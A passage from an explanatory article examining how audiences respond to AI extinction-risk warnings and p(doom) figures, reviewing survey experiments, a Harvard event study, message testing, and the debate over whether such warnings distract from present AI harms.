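In the replies on the Effective Altruism Forum, one person recalls Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, saying that people without a number tend to argue about a plain yes or no, so arguing about a percentage is an improvement. Another objects that p(doom) leaves out what people do about the danger, so it sounds like a constant of nature and encourages fatalism. A third prefers the Doomsday Clock, whose hands scientists move towards midnight when they think the world is in more danger. Everyone understood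 the clock as a plea to politicians to change course, not as a measured probability.

King labels the post "Complete speculation", based partly on arguments on Twitter. In September 2026, Coxon's warning, which gave no number, reached far more people than Hubinger's, which did, as King might have predicted. But Coxon was announcing a resignation and Hubinger was replying to it, so this was not a fair test of the effect of including a number.

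### How audiences react

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run in 2024, that tested whether stories about extinction make people care less about present problems. Hoes and Gilardi assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

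The extinction stories raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The stories did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. People in every group thought these harms were more likely than an existential disaster.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. In the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been due to chance.

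The experiments measured what people thought just after reading five headlines, which may not match the effect of several years of news. The rating scales also let people rate both dangers highly. Hoes and Gilardi tested headlines, not stated probabilities, so their results can't show whether "10%" alarms people more than "a serious risk". The article also introduces a small mutant statistic when it mentions the survey median of 5% and adds that people now call "this estimate" p(doom), although the term covers anyone's estimate.

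An event at Harvard in March 2026 had a clearer effect on people's p(doom) estimates. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk on why advanced AI could kill everyone, then answered objections from the physicist Greg Kestin and questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

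| How much they had heard before | People | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing. There was no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. The experts' result comes from only two people who changed their answers. The newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale in about an hour. An audience's p(doom) therefore partly reflects who they have just heard.

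Campaigners have also tested which warnings make people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans that tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

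The method compares messages with each other, so a message can come last and still persuade people. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a theme, and one unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health. Even so, the result supports King's suspicion that talk of extinction is a poor way to win over the general public, though it does not show whether removing the percentage would help.

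### Do the warnings crowd out present harms?

Critics of the extinction debate often say it helps AI companies and draws attention away from people AI is already harming. In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) quotes Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, as saying "AI is already killing us today". She blames lost jobs, spying, false information and the power that AI puts in a few hands. An article in The Wire Science suggests that companies warn about a hypothetical threat because doing so costs them much less than dealing with the harm they are doing now.

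*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) criticizes the argument that talk of extinction distracts people from real harms. In one version, the talk does this by increasing hype about AI and investment in it. But ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear, and more investment would not necessarily stop anyone from dealing with present harms. The paper accepts that executives could distract people by resisting regulation while promising to regulate themselves. That is a good reason to watch what companies ask governments to do, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

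In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to *Nature*, the philosopher Huw Price asks: why not care about both kinds of risk? Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that ordinary people can. The LessWrong post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* takes those results to mean that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

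The experiments can't show what happens inside governments. A newspaper reader can worry about both extinction and biased hiring software, but a minister with time for one bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the results leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords has warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. Finding out whether such fears have distracted them would require comparing hearings, grants and laws from before and after 2023.

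Campaigners answer that keeping quiet would mislead the public. They have a strong case when a researcher believes there is a 10% chance of extinction. If that researcher mentions only "risks", listeners will probably think of chatbots that give bad advice. But a bare "10%" can mislead them too, because it sounds like the result of a calculation. A researcher can avoid both problems by giving the number and admitting that it is a guess, as Hinton has done.

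Trippenbach and colleagues count human extinction among the risks of AI, but advise campaigning on jobs and children to build support for laws that would also reduce the other dangers. This strategy is harder to reconcile with the campaigners' argument. Jobs and children are real concerns, and nobody has to lie about them, but a parent who signs a petition about chatbots may not realize that the organizers are also trying to prevent human extinction.
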